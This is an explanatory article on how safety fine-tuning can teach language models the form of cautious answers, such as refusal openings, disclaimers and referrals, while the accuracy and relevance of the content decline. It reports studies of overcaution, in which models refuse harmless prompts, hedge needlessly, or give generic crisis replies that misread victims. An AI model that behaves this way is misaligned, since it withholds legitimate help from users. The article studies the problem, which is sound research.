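# How safety fine-tuning can teach a language model the form of a good answer and weaken its content

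## What safety fine-tuning trains, and what form and substance mean

Safety fine-tuning is further training that teaches a language model to decline harmful requests and handle risky ones carefully. Developers usually do it when turning a text predictor into a chat assistant. The training answers contain refusals, warnings, hedges and referrals to professional help, and a model trained on enough of them starts to produce the same features. These features are easy to copy, and a model can learn them while the rest of its answer becomes less accurate or less relevant. Some common scoring methods count this as an improvement. Researchers disagree about how often it happens and how serious it is.

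### The training stages

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text, which teaches it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not follow instructions (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). For example, when Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked OpenAI's base model GPT-3 in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more writing prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

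In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example answers and learns to reproduce them token by token. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss (the quantity that training tries to lower) is the cross-entropy

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token after the prompt and the answer so far. A token at probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token at 0.1 adds about 2.3. The formula counts all tokens equally, so in an answer about medicine, the dose and the word "please" add the same amount to the loss if the model gives them the same probability.

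SFT shows the model good answers but not which of two answers is better. Preference training adds that comparison. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, its loss is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's. In the reinforcement learning (RL) that follows, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting far from the SFT model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of several later methods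 that *InstructionCP* (2024) describes, trains on the ranked pairs without a separate reward model.

The reward can also come from code or a judge model instead of human rankings. In mathematics, a few lines of code can check the final answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a verifiable reward. Open-ended advice can't be checked this way, so some developers have a judge model score each answer against a written checklist, or rubric.

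Any of these stages can update every weight in the model or only a few. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, and the layer computes with $W + BA$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ and $A$ together hold 65,536, about 0.4% as many. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) put the share of a whole model's weights that LoRA usually trains at under 1%.

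Safety fine-tuning uses safety data in these stages, sometimes very little of it. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples, including 13 they wrote for safety. Each of the 13 answers refused all or part of a toxic or malicious request and explained why. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten that had malicious intent.

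### Form and substance

Suppose the leaflet for a fictional painkiller limits adults to four tablets a day, and someone asks how many an adult can safely take in a day. Answer (a) reads: "No more than four in 24 hours. If you have liver disease, ask a pharmacist first." Answer (b) reads: "I'm not a medical professional, and any medicine can be dangerous if misused. Please speak to your doctor or pharmacist before taking it. Adults can generally take up to eight tablets in 24 hours."

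Form means the features of an answer that a writer could copy without knowing the subject, such as refusal wording, disclaimers, referrals and layout. Substance means correct, relevant and sufficient content. The first two sentences of (b) are all form, because they would fit unchanged in an answer about any other medicine. If thousands of training answers open that way, the opening is a template. The substance of (b) depends on one number, which is wrong by a factor of two.

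Refusal rate doesn't distinguish between these answers, since neither one declines. A cruder measure that searches for stock phrases might even count (b) as a refusal and therefore as cautious. Answer (b) also scores higher on tone or carefulness, because it has a disclaimer, a general warning and a referral where (a) has one short condition. Answer (a) scores higher only when the answers are checked against the leaflet. A third possible answer gives the warning and the referral but no number. It contains nothing false, but it leaves the person no better informed. Researchers call this over-refusal when the question was harmless.

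The measurement problem in this artificial example also occurs in real evaluations. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on any safety benchmark. It also shows that answers with the same refusal label can differ greatly. Two models received a request for insults to use on a relative, and the automatic grader marked both as having complied. One had produced a stream of abuse, with a toxicity score of 0.899 out of 1. The other had made a rambling remark about the economy and scored 0.040.

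A judge that compares whole answers does not necessarily fix this. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on the 1,000 chat-style LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked maths problems. The chat-style copy got 14.7% of a school maths test right and the maths copy got 46.5%. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the chat-style copy's answers in 84.4% of comparisons and the maths copy's in 0.24%. This was not a safety experiment, and the judge did better on questions that required linking several facts, where it favoured the more accurate model by 57% to 20%. The maths result is still one of the clearest published examples of a judge preferring form to substance. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes a general problem, common to benchmarks and training rewards, in which a safety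 score rises while the property it is meant to measure stays uncertain.

A model can learn the same preference in training. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model that Ouyang and colleagues trained replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the unpredictable factors, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. The researchers suspected that the cause was their instructions to contractors to reward epistemic humility. The contractors may have rewarded hedging, and the reward model would then have learned to reward it too.

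Measuring substance requires a reference to check against, which is slow to build. *KrishokChat* (Reza, Nimi and Shahid, 2026), a benchmark of farming advice in Bengali, links every chemical in its reference answers to the government publication it came from. Its strictest score requires the chemical, dose and unit all to match. Even when given the right source text, the six systems tested produced chemical hallucinations, which a measure of tone would not detect, at rates between 4.05% and 7.00%.

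### The alignment tax, and the effect that runs the other way

Before most current safety training existed, people already worried that making a model better behaved might make it less able. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) called this loss of ability an alignment "tax" and measured it for a very light intervention. They put a long prompt, made of 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, before each task. On two tests of Python coding, the smaller models did worse with the prompt, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On a word-prediction test, models of every size did slightly worse with it.

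Ouyang and colleagues found a tax from actual training. After RL on human preferences, their models lost ground to GPT-3 on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), on choosing sensible continuations (HellaSwag) and on French-to-English translation. Their remedy was to mix pretraining text back in, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{pretrain}}\left[\log \pi_{\text{RL}}(x)\right]$$

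The first bracket is the reward minus the penalty for drifting from the SFT model, where $\pi$ is the probability each model gives to the text. The last term is the pretraining objective, and $\gamma$ sets its strength. Mixing in this objective reduced the drops in performance on every dataset. The model then scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on the other three. Raising $\beta$ to hold the model closer to its starting point worked less well. It lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored performance on SQuAD or DROP.

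Neither of these older papers measured safety fine-tuning in the present sense. Askell and colleagues tested a prompt, while Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training and let the model comply with harmful requests. The narrower term "safety tax" means the decline in a model's other abilities that safety fine-tuning itself causes.

Readers often confuse the safety tax with its converse, which researchers have studied more. In the converse, a developer takes a model that already refuses harmful requests, trains it on some harmless task, and finds that it refuses less. Fraser and colleagues saw this in both of their open models, of 1 and 7 billion parameters, with two general instruction datasets that contained no safety questions. More recently, Reza and colleagues found that fine-tuning on their farming data made a model far better at general farming questions than the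 strongest untuned model, but also reduced its refusals of unsafe queries, a result they label exploratory. Both effects can happen to one model, one after the other. Studies of the converse check whether the model still refuses, but studies of the safety tax have to check whether its answers are still accurate, because accuracy often falls in models that still refuse properly.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

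The superficial alignment hypothesis, named by Zhou and colleagues, holds that nearly everything a model knows and can do comes from pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. This suggests that the tax should be small, or at least that the underlying knowledge should survive. Their evidence was LIMA, a model they fine-tuned without RL on 1,000 examples with varied prompts and a uniform style. Human raters judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still describes the hypothesis as a dominant perspective.

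Taken literally, the claim that fine-tuning teaches only style is too strong. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned models on growing numbers of examples and sorted the mistakes by type. Formatting errors had mostly stopped falling by 100 examples, so style takes few examples to teach. But reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew, and accuracy rose with the number of examples along a power law.

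Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that the original wording was too vague to test, and they offer a replacement. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at performance level $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level with access to the model:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

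On this reading, the hypothesis is that a very short program can get a pretrained model to do many hard tasks, and no longer that fine-tuning adds nothing. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the pretrained Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on school maths, while none of the three pretrained models tested reached 30% unaided. This is good support for the weaker claim, but the main tests covered maths, translation and instruction following, and none involved refusing a request.

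Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, separate form from function more sharply. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model with SFT on just eight three-line sums, all with wrong answers, and then with RL on real maths problems. Its accuracy reached 69.30%, against 60.71% when the SFT stage used correct worked solutions and 35.00% with no SFT. The wrong sums could not have taught the model arithmetic, so they taught it the layout of an answer, and RL produced the rest of the improvement. But the same experiments show that SFT can change more than layout. Before any RL, accuracy fell from 43.61% to 13.80% as the share of corrupted solutions rose to 100%. These results come from one small model and one dataset.

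For safety, the most direct test is by Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They froze all of the base version of Llama 2 except the final layer, which converts the model's internal state into a choice of token, and trained that layer to imitate the official chat version. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the harm score on a set of dangerous requests dropped from 3.84 to 1.00, matching the chat model's. Maths accuracy rose only from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for the chat model. Fine-tuning the same base model on LIMA's examples, which include 13 refusals, raised its harm score to 4.63, so the encouraging safety result from the 65-billion-parameter LIMA did not hold for this model.

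The evidence therefore supports the hypothesis for some models and some tasks, and refusal on Llama 2 is one of the better-supported cases. Retraining the final layer, which left the model's internal processing unchanged, was enough to reproduce the chat model's safety scores. This does not prove that the chat model itself learned nothing deeper. Chen and colleagues also found that the base and chat models differed most in roughly the first ten tokens of an answer, and that the retrained final layer removed nearly all of those differences.

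## How refusal training learns the wording first

Alignment changes the opening tokens most, partly because the training answers are most alike there. Refusals of different requests may all begin with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", while most of what follows depends on the request. Supervised fine-tuning strengthens whatever the examples have in common, so a model can learn the shared words before it learns which requests call for them.

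### Why repeated words add up

SFT computes a gradient for every token in the training answers. The gradient gives the direction in which changing the weights affects that token's loss fastest, and each update is based on the sum of these gradients. In an idealised case, suppose 1,000 answers share an opening, and each contributes a gradient of length 1 for the same opening token. If these gradients all point the same way, their sum has length 1,000. Now suppose each answer also contributes a gradient of length 1 for one token of specific content, such as a dose in one answer and a court deadline in another. If these gradients are unrelated, their sum has a length of only about 32, the square root of 1,000.

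Both figures come from one formula. For $N$ gradients $g_i$ of length 1, whose average similarity between pairs is $\rho$ (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions),

$$\left\|\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\right\|^2 = N + N(N-1)\rho$$

The gap is even wider for any single answer. A small step of size $\eta$ along the sum lowers the loss on the shared token by about $1{,}000\eta$, because all 1,000 gradients for that token point the same way. It lowers the loss on each specific token by only about $\eta$, because only one gradient contributes. Some safety datasets, such as DirectRefusal, come close to the extreme case by pairing every harmful prompt with the same short refusal.

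This advantage fades during training. A token's gradient shrinks as its probability approaches 1, so once the model reliably produces the opening, the tokens specific to each answer make up most of what is left to learn. The arithmetic therefore explains why the model learns the wording before the content, but not why it would never learn the content, unless a short training run ends first.

Real gradients fall between identical and unrelated, because the same opening token has a somewhat different gradient after each prompt and facts from one field overlap. With $\rho = 0.1$, the 1,000 gradients add to about 318. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured a related similarity at the first token of the answer, comparing harmful prompts, ordinary prompts, and harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a python process". The harmful prompts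 and the harmless ones with alarming words stayed highly similar throughout safety training. By the paper's analysis, training a model to refuse one prompt raises its chance of refusing another roughly in proportion to this similarity, so refusals spread to harmless questions.

Three base models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters showed this effect when trained on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. They went on to refuse more than 20% of the prompts that sounded alarming but were harmless. In the early and middle parts of training, the smallest model gave refusals a combined probability of about 10% even when asked what happens when a hurricane forms. It would usually still have answered, so counting refusals would have missed the change.

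Lu and colleagues then tested the explanation by training the models to represent the two kinds of prompt differently before the safety training. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts not used in that earlier step, Qwen2.5-7B's answer rate rose from 34% to 71%, while its safety score fell only from 0.95 to 0.94. Llama-3-8B's answer rate rose from 59% to 85%, though it lost a few points on several knowledge tests. This is better evidence than the correlation alone, because reducing the similarity reduced the over-refusal.

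### Why the change stays near the start

The wording that refusals share comes at the start of the answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7B's chat version began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. When they compared each chat model with its base model token by token, the predictions differed far more in the first few tokens than later on.

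They also found that an answer's opening words strongly affect whether the rest is harmful. The Llama 2 base model, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. A base model's training text contains many apologies followed by refusals, so it can continue the refusal without safety training. Safety training can therefore achieve a low rate of harmful answers by making a few opening words more likely, and standard training objectives don't reward further changes.

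*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation of the same pattern. A base model already continues a long enough beginning consistently, so later tokens produce little gradient and the first update barely changes the model's predictions for them. The same is true of each later update, for both SFT and DPO, so the changes stay concentrated at the start of the response.

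This outcome depends on the training method. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages made three models avoid unsafe text much more strongly than standard DPO did. The effect lasted well past the opening, with average suppression of unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 rising from 3.3 to 9.0. However, a model could avoid harmful text this firmly and still give inaccurate safe answers.

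In one example from Chen and colleagues, who retrained only a base model's final layer, the question asked for the total cost of three kinds of pastry, which is $694. The base model added the three prices per dozen, ignored how many dozen of each there were, and answered $203. With the retrained layer, it began "To find the total cost", set out the steps like the chat model, and got all three subtotals right, but then added them incorrectly and answered $894. The layout helped with most of the problem because it led the model to write out the multiplications, but it didn't prevent the error in the final addition.

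### Taking refusals apart

The most direct test of the shared-wording argument is to change the wording and keep everything else the same. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split refusals into a refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. In the safety dataset they started from, Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, 1,922 of the 2,163 answers open with a refusal and then explain it.

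They took 256 of these examples and had a larger model rewrite the answers into several versions. Then they mixed each version with the same 1,024 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used a memory-saving form of LoRA and the same settings throughout. To measure over-refusal, they used the harmless prompts in two benchmarks, XSTest and OKTest, which resemble dangerous ones ("How do I blow up a balloon?"). AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct supplied the harmful prompts. These are the shares of prompts that Llama-3.1-8B complied with:

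| Safety answers used in training | XSTest, harmless | OKTest, harmless | AdvBench, harmful | MaliciousInstruct, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Rationale, then statement | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Statement only | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Rationale only | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Rationale only, in generic terms | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
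| Rationale only, naming the request | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| One of 15 statements, then rationale | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Removing the refusal statement raised compliance with harmless XSTest prompts from 0.39 to 0.71. Rationales that named the request, such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal" instead of "this kind of behavior is illegal", raised it to 0.80. Compliance with harmful prompts rose by at most four percentage points. Mistral's compliance on XSTest rose similarly, from 0.49 to 0.75 and then 0.83, but its compliance on MaliciousInstruct rose from 0.00 to 0.06 and then 0.08. With GPT-5.1 as the judge instead, Mistral's MaliciousInstruct figures were 0.00, 0.00 and 0.01. The reduction in safety is therefore small, and its measured size depends partly on the judge.

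Moving the refusal statement to the end, with its words unchanged, recovered about two thirds of the improvement on XSTest, so position matters. Putting "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale lowered compliance from 0.71 to 0.44, almost as low as a real refusal statement did, even though the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. When someone asked how to fix a cracked pipe, the model trained this way warned that pipes can be dangerous and recommended a plumber, while the rationale-only model explained how to use epoxy putty. The model seems to learn to associate a fixed opening with cautious answers, whatever the opening's words mean.

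If repetition is the problem, varied wording should help. Using 15 different statements did raise Llama's compliance to 0.55, but Gemma's stayed at 0.44, the same as with the fixed statement. Mistral became less safe, complying with 10% of AdvBench prompts instead of 1%. Varying the wording may not have helped more because the 15 statements were all phrasings of one apology and still had a lot in common.

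The amount of data also mattered, as expected from the arithmetic. When Kim and Kim increased the safety examples from 256 to 2,048, Llama's compliance with harmless XSTest prompts fell from 0.48 to 0.16 if the answers were refusal statements alone, but barely changed (0.71 to 0.70) if they were rationales alone. Length doesn't explain the difference, because training on only the first sentence of each rationale, which is about as long as a refusal statement, gave a compliance of 0.74. The effect also appeared in a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 0.42 with refusal statements and rationales together and 0.79 with rationales alone.

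The entropy of the first token suggests what the models had learned. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and it is 0 when the model is certain. On harmful prompts, Llama's first-token entropy was 0.04 after training on both parts and 1.11 after training on rationales. On harmless XSTest prompts, it was 0.25 and 0.84. The model trained on both parts was nearly certain how to begin, even for many questions it should have answered.

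For the second measurement, they blanked out one word of the prompt at a time and recorded how the model's uncertainty changed. They inspected the results for 79 harmless prompts. With the rationale-only model, the influential words carried the meaning of the question in 78 cases. With the statement-trained model, that was true in only seven cases, and in 48 the risky word had the most influence.

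They also tried to create this association deliberately by adding the refusal statement only to the 51 or so answers whose prompts contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless questions about shooting photos or goals fell from 0.88 to 0.72. It stayed at 0.88 or 0.90 when they chose other words. The result for "money" was less clear. Compliance with money questions dropped from 0.60 to 0.36 when they tied the statement to that word, but it also dropped to 0.42 when they tied it to any of the other four. Each figure is based on 50 questions, so only the larger differences are informative.

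The gradient argument can't be the whole explanation, however, because the effect also appears without training. In another experiment, Kim and Kim put a handful of example answers in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. Llama complied with 52% of the harmless XSTest prompts when the example refusals had both parts and 81% when they had only rationales. A pretrained model tends to continue any regular pattern it has just read, and fine-tuning probably builds on this tendency.

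The 61% refusal rate for Llama on harmless prompts may also overstate the problem, because the judge counted any answer with a disclaimer as a refusal, even when the requested information followed. This strict rule matched human labels well (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement beyond chance), but some of the "refused" prompts may have received a useful answer after an apology. In one example, the model said that it had no body and so could not shoot a goal, then gave sensible advice on shooting, which is better for the reader than a flat refusal. Meta's own chat version of the same Llama model complied with 85% of the harmless prompts and 7% of the AdvBench prompts, so a full commercial training process can largely avoid the problem seen with this small recipe.

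In Kim and Kim's experiments, the template harmed the models' judgement about when to answer but had no consistent effect on what they knew. Average scores on six general tests barely differed. Llama scored 54.08 when trained with both the refusal statement and the rationale, and 53.25 with the rationale only, while Mistral scored 47.06 and 47.70. Scores on single tests changed more, and in conflicting directions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 school and professional subjects, Llama fell from 52.34 to 46.53 without the refusal statement, while Mistral rose from 46.55 to 50.89. Kim and Kim call the differences negligible, which is fair for the averages, but six points on MMLU is a sizeable change. Because the two models moved in opposite directions, it looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of the wording. Kim and Kim also didn't test a model trained on the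 ordinary instructions alone, so their results can't show how much the safety data itself affected the scores.

### Fourteen answers for 8,019 prompts

A template can also be well written. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) wanted refusals that would support a person in crisis instead of just turning them away. They wrote 14 model answers that drew on methods such as Psychological First Aid, and a psychology expert reviewed them. Each answer declines gently, suggests a calming or self-help step, refers the person to outside help and closes with encouragement. They matched these answers to 8,019 prompts about self-harm, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons and violence, an average of about 570 prompts per answer.

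They then compared two ways of getting this behaviour from Qwen 3.5 27B. One was a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that described the structure and told the model to adapt it to the person. The other was LoRA fine-tuning on about 7,000 of the pairs. Another model wrote a reasoning passage for each pair, so the reasoning could vary with the prompt, but the answers came from the same 14. A judge model scored the results on 500 held-out prompts, rating relevance and psychological grounding from 1 to 5.

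| Qwen 3.5 27B | Refused | Referred to help | Psychological grounding | Relevance | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic prompt | 90.6% | 64.8% | 3.38 | 3.90 | 71.9 |
| PsychoSafe prompt | 96.0% | 95.2% | 4.56 | 4.52 | 92.0 |
| Fine-tuned, generic prompt | 100.0% | 99.8% | 3.86 | 3.37 | 82.7 |
| Fine-tuned, PsychoSafe prompt | 99.8% | 99.1% | 3.78 | 3.38 | 82.0 |

Fine-tuning made the model refuse and give referrals almost every time, but relevance fell from 3.90 to 3.37. Giving the original model the PsychoSafe prompt instead raised relevance to 4.52, but adding the same prompt after fine-tuning made almost no difference. Fine-tuning still raised the combined score by more than ten points, because refusals and referrals make up half of it. Anyone who looked only at that score would conclude that fine-tuning had improved the original model in every respect.

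Barmina and colleagues found that the answers with low relevance were mostly generic crisis responses that ignored the person's situation. The model sometimes treated factual questions as emergencies or referred people to the wrong service. It also mistook some victims and witnesses for people planning violence, and invited them to reflect on their morals when they needed practical guidance. These answers have the right form, but some would insult the person asking.

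On the wider tests, MMLU accuracy fell from 84.4% to 80.2% after fine-tuning, while HellaSwag accuracy stayed at about 64%. Prompting also reduced accuracy on one test. The PsychoSafe prompt left MMLU accuracy intact but lowered HellaSwag accuracy by five points compared with the generic prompt.

On XSTest, with no system prompt, fine-tuning cut refusals of harmless prompts from 13.2% to 3.6% and refusals of the matching unsafe prompts from 59.0% to 17.0%. The fine-tuned model refused less often in general, except where a prompt triggered the template. The PsychoSafe prompt instead raised both rates, to 24.0% and 78.5%.

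The researchers attribute the drop on unsafe prompts to narrow training data, which covered only five domains. But on SORRY-Bench, a test with 44 categories of unsafe request, the same fine-tuned model complied with none of the basic prompts, while the original complied with 17.1%. Many of those categories also lie outside the five domains, so topic alone doesn't explain the difference between the two benchmarks. They used different judge models, which may account for part of it.

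PsychoSafe had no comparison group with thousands of individually written answers, so the drop in relevance could come from the repetition, the narrow range of topics or both. The errors it reports fit repetition well. The training data gave hundreds of different people the same reply, so ignoring the details of a prompt was an effective way to lower the training loss.

### Why tone is easier to learn than facts

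Researchers had seen models learn style without substance before they studied it in refusals. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best fine-tuned model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But more of this general training data did not improve accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and accuracy fell on some tests. In one example, the fine-tuned model answered a technical question with the same overview, list and summary as ChatGPT, but everything in the answer was wrong. The raters often lacked the expertise or time to notice such errors. When the researchers trained on ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in the test, accuracy rose sharply, so fine-tuning could teach facts if the data targeted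 them.

In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) compared fine-tuned models with their base models and found that LoRA mainly changed the first 5% of the tokens in each sentence. The rest was largely what the base model would have written. Increasing the training data from 1,000 examples to 52,000 or 326,000 hardly changed the quality of the LoRA models' answers, including their factual accuracy. Full fine-tuning changed whole sentences and made the answers less factual.

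They also describe models that answered correctly and then added made-up text, apparently to match the length of the training answers. These experiments didn't include safety questions, but they are relevant to the results above because Lu and colleagues, Kim and Kim, and Barmina and colleagues all used LoRA or a variant of it. Some of the tendency to learn openings may come from that method.

In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) compared how well fine-tuning teaches tone and facts. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro to write in one of ten tones, such as formal or sarcastic, and a judge model matched answers to tones with 96.3% accuracy. They then fine-tuned the same model on 259 Wikipedia articles about events that came after its training data, and it answered only 11% of questions about those events correctly.

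Zhao and colleagues argue against the conclusion that fine-tuning can teach style but not facts. The two tasks differ in several ways at once, so they ran almost 4,000 further experiments to test those differences separately. Whether the model was learning about itself or about the outside world made no significant difference. Accuracy fell roughly along a power law as the number of facts grew from 20 to 4,000, even though the training data grew in proportion. Question-and-answer pairs taught facts much better than articles did. Models also struggled to use newly learned facts in the middle of a longer chain of reasoning.

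A refusal template is at the easy end of all these scales. It contains very little information, and the model is trained on it in the same question-and-answer format that people later use. Specialised advice may involve thousands of facts, many of them numbers, which Zhao and colleagues found much harder to teach than categories. Their fine-tuned models nearly always got a number's order of magnitude right but often got the number itself wrong, for instance giving 912 donors to a campaign that had 578. An error of that size, such as eight tablets instead of four in the painkiller example, is hard to spot in a fluent answer.

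## How safety updates disturb knowledge, and whether the knowledge is lost

A model stores its facts in the same weights that safety fine-tuning changes, so learning a refusal template can lower its accuracy on questions that are not in the safety data. Sometimes the training damages the knowledge. In other cases the knowledge survives, but the model has learned a way of answering that doesn't use it. Both cause the same drop in test scores, but only the second is easy to reverse.

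### Why one update can help safety and hurt knowledge

Let $L_S$ be the loss on the safety data and $L_K$ the loss on a set of factual questions, with gradients $g_S$ and $g_K$. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g_S$, which lowers $L_S$ if the step is small enough. Expanding $L_K$ around $\theta$ gives the effect of the same step on knowledge:

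$$L_K(\theta - \eta g_S) - L_K(\theta) \approx -\eta\, g_S \cdot g_K + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_S^\top H_K\, g_S$$

The inner product $g_S \cdot g_K$ multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. If it is negative, the gradients conflict, and a small step that improves safety makes the factual answers worse. $H_K$ is the curvature of the knowledge loss, meaning how fast its gradient changes as the weights move.

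For example, a model might have only two weights, with $g_S = (1, -0.5)$, $g_K = (0.2, 1)$ and $\eta = 0.1$. The inner product is $0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3$, so the knowledge loss rises by about 0.03. The step lowers the first weight by 0.1, which reduces the knowledge loss by 0.02, and raises the second weight by 0.05, which increases the loss by 0.05. If the curvature is 1 in every direction, the last term adds another 0.006. For a single token, a rise of 0.03 would lower a probability of 0.90 to about 0.87. That would rarely change an answer, but a training run can take thousands of steps.

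In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the same expression for reasoning models. They compare an update that includes safety data with one that doesn't, and the difference in reasoning performance is $-\eta$ times the inner product, plus a remainder that shrinks with $\eta^2$. They use this result to argue for gradient projection, which removes the conflicting part of each safety gradient. They conclude that a safety update doesn't harm reasoning when the inner product is zero or positive, but this holds only if the remainder is negligible.

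The remainder matters most for knowledge the model has learned well. At a minimum of the knowledge loss, $g_K$ is zero, so the first term is also zero whatever the safety gradient is. The curvature term can then raise the loss but not lower it. In the two-weight example, the rise of 0.006 would remain. A real model is not at an exact minimum for every fact, so both terms contribute.

Cutting the learning rate $\eta$ tenfold shrinks the first term tenfold and the second a hundredfold. But ten small steps in one direction end at the same place as one large step, so a lower rate helps only if training stops sooner or follows a different path. In practice it often helps. *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a lower rate substantially reduced the loss of general capabilities from fine-tuning on specialised data.

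Measuring the conflict in a real model is difficult. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compared training gradients with the direction from an aligned model's weights back to its pretrained ones. Over all the weights, the cosine between the two (1 means the same direction) was only about 0.006, even when they were significantly correlated. In one layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, counting only the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most raised the cosine from 0.029 to 0.119.

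A cosine of 0.006 is about 200 times larger than the cosine of two random directions in a space of a billion dimensions, which is typically about 0.00003. This comparison is rough because real gradients are not random directions, but it shows why a near-zero cosine for the whole model is weak evidence that safety training does not affect knowledge. The whole-model cosine can also hide large conflicts in particular places, as the second weight in the example shows. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) reports that the conflict is concentrated in certain attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

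### How new facts displace old ones

The derivation applies to any training data, but researchers have studied it most closely for data that contains facts the model doesn't know. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, simple questions such as where a place is or who founded a company. They asked each question with ten different sets of examples. A fact was "highly known" if the model's top answer was right every time, and "unknown" if the model never gave the right answer, even with repeated sampling. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

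The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped after 5 to 10 passes through the data, where accuracy on separate questions peaked, the models had learned few of the unknown facts, and these had done almost no harm. After 50 passes the models had learned all of them and gave more wrong answers to other questions. A linear formula fitted the results well, explaining 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

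$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

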